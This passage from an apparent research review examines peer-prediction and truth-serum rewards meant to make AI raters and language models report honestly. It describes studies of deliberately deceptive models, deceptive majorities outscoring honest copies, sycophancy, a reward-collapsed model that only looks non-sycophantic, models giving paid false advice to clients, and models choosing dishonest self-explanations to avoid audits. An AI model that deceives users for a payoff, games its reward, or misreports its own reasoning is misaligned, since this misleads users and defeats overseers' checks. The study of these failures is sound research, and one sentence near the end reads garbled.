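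Two assumptions limit how far this theorem applies to AI raters. It assumes that learners know what every strategy would have earned, while a model in training usually gets scores only for the answers it gave. The proof also assumes that each kind of agreement is more likely than each kind of disagreement. In the seller example, two buyers are both dissatisfied 16.25% of the time, but each kind of disagreement happens 18.75% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover this example. Honest reporting still earns 0.08 there, so the result may well extend to such cases.

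The raters also have no shared cue to follow, such as whether a listing looks polished. Two raters who both report on polish can earn 0.5 per item, so the same self-reinforcing process could lead them to report on that instead.

The revised paper adds a condition to the theorem. The proof is the only evidence for the result, as the paper acknowledges that its simulations don't test the theorem. They used signals that violate the theorem's assumptions and counted agreement on uninformative reports as convergence.

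### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested peer scores as a training reward. An answer scores higher if it helps a separate model, the expert, predict another model's answer. They scored several models' answers to each question, then trained a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

They collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the correct answers only to measure the results. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse the damage with 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about 60 times smaller. This second round restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge model restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

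Such a small expert can be useful because it only has to predict one model's text better when it is given another's, which it can do without access to the right answer. The answers included written reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the expert had a lot of text to predict.

The researchers also tested whether scores could distinguish honest from deceptive copies of a model without any training. Ordinary judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores still worked when the gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so another model's answer barely changes its forecast. A weak expert relies on that answer more, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more and scores worse. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead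 people through ordinary training on human feedback, which is a more realistic test than telling a model to deceive.

The training experiment had favorable conditions, though, because only one of the four copies of Llama that supplied answers was told to deceive. The result shows that a mostly honest group can help correct a deceptive model. The same training had little effect on models that nobody had made deceptive.

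### Where those scores go wrong

A larger expert can make peer scores worse than useless. This table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer score | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
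| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score tends to have a low correlation with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can't explain the negative correlations. With the largest expert, correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones.

The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal, and size alone doesn't determine how well an expert works. In one pairing, a 360-million-parameter expert gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions. In another, a 3-billion-parameter expert judging 7-billion-parameter models did so on only 44%. The researchers recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers, so the center still needs some way to find out the truth.

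The results also varied by subject. Within groups of related subjects, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects. Ratings of a seller rarely depend on long chains of reasoning, so I expect them to behave more like the subjects where the method did badly.

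Peer scores can also favor a deceptive majority. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies outscored honest ones when at least half the copies were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

With the small expert, a copy generally scored higher if it alone became honest, whatever the others did. Comparing the scores of honest and deceptive copies wouldn't show this. The result is encouraging for training, but a center that excludes low scorers from a mostly deceptive group could still remove the honest copies.

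### The truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of a user's opinion, and kept 100 for the final test. For each training question, the model SmolLM3-3B produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast of how many people would answer "true." They treated the 64 responses as the crowd, computed each one's truth-serum score and trained the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones.

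Sycophancy was measured by how often adding the user's opinion to a test question changed the answer. This rate fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the user's opinion fell by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The truth serum should discourage flattery because an answer that merely repeats the user's opinion carries no information about the question. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, such an answer scores lower on average than an honest one, as long as the forecasts take the flatterers into account. They don't prove that training will reduce flattery.

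They then changed the reward to see which parts mattered. These are the changes in the rate of flipped answers, in percentage points:

| Reward | Prompt asks only for an answer | Prompt also asks for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −24.0 (collapsed) |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | −20.9 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | −21.9 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | −24.0 |
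| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | +0.5 |
| Robust version with a fixed total payment | +0.2 | −3.6 |

The information score alone fails because nothing keeps the forecasts accurate. Suppose the user favors "true" and 80% of responses say "true", but every response forecasts that only 60% will. Answering "true" then scores $\ln(0.8/0.6) = +0.29$, while answering "false" scores $\ln(0.2/0.4) = -0.69$. Training on these scores makes "true" more common, whether or not it is correct. The prediction score normally prevents this because a response that forecasts 80% scores better than one that forecasts 60%. As forecasts approach the actual share, "true" is no longer more common than forecast and loses its advantage.

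In the run without the prediction score, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question when the prompt also asked for a forecast. A model that always answers "true" never changes its answer under pressure, so it appears to have no sycophancy, even though it is right only about half the time. A second model, Phi-3, collapsed in the same way even with the full reward. The researchers had planned to keep whichever version changed its answers least under pressure, but for Phi-3 they chose an earlier version by hand. They recognized the collapse from the model's accuracy, which they needed the correct answers to measure, and the method is supposed to work without those.

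This account doesn't explain why the prediction score works on its own, since that score depends on the forecast and not on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues guess that the prompt's statement that surprisingly common answers earn a reward may discourage flattery, whatever the actual reward is. Their other guess is that responses that give the majority's answer may also forecast that majority more accurately. Until someone tests these guesses, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the truth serum's logic.

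The robust version of the truth serum did not help, although it has the stronger guarantee for small groups. The Peer Truth Serum, which asks for no forecast, worked about as well as the full truth serum. The researchers conjecture that giving higher rewards for rarer answers explains the difference. The robust version rewards matching another response no matter how common that answer has become, so it does not counter a drift toward the user's opinion. But its scores also depend on only two other responses instead of all 64, so noise could explain the failure.

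Always inverting the truth scores as well as honesty here too, since inverted answers carry the same information. Training doesn't normally lead there, because it would have to pass through a mixture of honest and inverted answers that reveals less. The Dasgupta–Ghosh payments in the seller example show the same obstacle. If all raters invert a fraction $z$ of their reports, they earn

$$0.08\,(1-2z)^2,$$

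which falls from 0.08 at full honesty to zero when half of the reports are inverted, and then rises back to 0.08. A group that starts out mostly honest is therefore pushed toward honesty, while one that starts out mostly inverted is pushed toward inversion.

The reward did not significantly reduce flipped answers in three other models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B), although Qwen3-4B started with a flip rate of only 10% and had little room to improve. In separate conversations where users kept pushing back, all five models held their positions longer on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each run was done only once. Ordinary training is a better choice when correct answers are available. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on correct answers reduced its flips to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation.

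### Judges that score one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, come closer to rating, because their models judge another model's answers. One model proposes answers to exam questions, and three judges each label them correct or incorrect. The judges earn scores under Kong's determinant mechanism, and each judge's score is the sum of its payments from comparisons with the other two. After each round, an algorithm shifts each judge's probabilities toward the verdicts that raise its score. This leaves the underlying models unchanged. A majority vote of the judges then decides the answer. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

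| Test | Best single judge before | Best alternative method | Majority vote after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that their method beats the alternatives by about 9 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on MMLU. But two of the three judges were much weaker than the third, which lowers the scores of methods that combine their votes. Compared with the best judge alone, the gains are 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, the final score is still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

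These gains are probably weak evidence about honesty. Nobody had given the judges a reason to lie, and a judge that already reports what it believes has no reason to change under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Yet one judge's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 57% to 86%, and all three judges finished within about a point of one another. The process seems more likely to have combined their knowledge by drawing them toward a shared verdict. That improves accuracy when the judges who know the answer prevail, but could reduce it when the judges share a mistake.

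The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the judges run separately, but models that run separately often make the same mistakes, as the previous section showed. One of the judges was also the model that wrote the answers. The proof that the judges end up reporting honestly also assumes that they start out close to honest.

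### Raters with something to gain

All three experiments reward models for answering questions that have a correct answer, and none offers a competing reward for a false answer. An agent that rates a supplier may have seen things no other rater saw, and its owner may profit from a false rating. If the owner trains the agent to maximize profit, a $5 gain from lying counts toward the same total as the peer score, so the center has to offer payments as large as it would for a person. The retrained models also had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so leading models may respond differently.

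The closest test of a model that could gain by misreporting did not use peer scoring. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) told small models to advise a client on the position of a red circle on a line numbered from 0 to 20. The client would move to whatever number the model reported. In one version, the model was told it would receive the highest simulated payment if the client ended up exactly three units to one side of the circle.

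When the prompt also stated the circle's true position, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL gave the best-paid false number in all 120 cases. Gemma 3 4B did so in 19. When the smaller Qwen model had to read the position from a picture, it gave the best-paid number in only 87 cases, although it read all 120 correctly when asked directly. In a later study, the prompt also said that the client wanted the truth. Three of the four models still gave a false number every time the prompt stated the position.

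These models may have treated the payoff as an instruction. The Qwen models also shifted the number correctly in all 120 pictures when the prompt told them to, and under one of five wordings of the payoff, the smaller model almost never gave the best-paid number. Whether they did may not matter much for a marketplace, because an owner who mentions a commission in an agent's prompt could get false ratings without asking for them.

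### Would a promised score make reports more honest?

A stated payoff changes a model's reports most reliably when the prompt shows which report earns the most. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial Qwen and DeepSeek models which parts of a question had influenced their answers. A checker could test a model's claim by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed.

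Under one rule, the checker mostly tested the parts that the model reported as important. Because the tests were noisy, each one lowered the model's score on average, so the highest-scoring report was that nothing had influenced it. Under the other rule, the checks didn't depend on what the model reported, and the honest report scored best. The models chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected score, they almost always picked the one with the highest, which was dishonest under the first rule and honest under the second. When they had only a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often.

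Other experiments suggest that vaguer promises have smaller effects. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and calendar problems and promised it praise for either caution or confidence. The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of answers when promised praise for caution, and in 4.2% when promised praise for confidence. At one level of reasoning effort, its accuracy was the same under both promises. At the other, it got three more of the 24 answers right when promised praise for caution. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), removing the hypothetical payments from the prompt hardly changed how consistently a GPT model made choices. A Qwen model became less consistent as the stakes grew, so larger promised payments may not help.

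A center that uses peer prediction can't easily write a menu of expected scores, because a rating's score depends on how the other raters report. A full table of payments might also show raters that constant praise pays best, as players in the Halloween game discovered. The center could instead tell raters that honest ratings score higher, but that is true only under the theory's assumptions. None of these experiments tested the effect of telling AI raters this.

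Spot checks are easier to describe truthfully, but Zhang and colleagues' result is a reason not to choose them based on what raters report. Suppose the center checks half of all complaints and no praise, fines raters 50 dollars for a failed check, and wrongly fails 10% of honest reports. An honest complaint then costs the rater 2.50 dollars on average, while praise costs nothing. The center can fix this by assigning some checks regardless of the report. In simulations of an agent that always maximized its score, assigning 10% of the checks this way made about 98% of its claims truthful.

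An agent's decisions may offer another check. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a medical decision. If the stated probability reflected all the model's relevant information, the decision should add no information about the diagnosis. The decisions did add information, though only slightly for the strongest models. Similarly, if an agent rates a supplier highly but stops buying from it, its purchases may be more informative than its rating.
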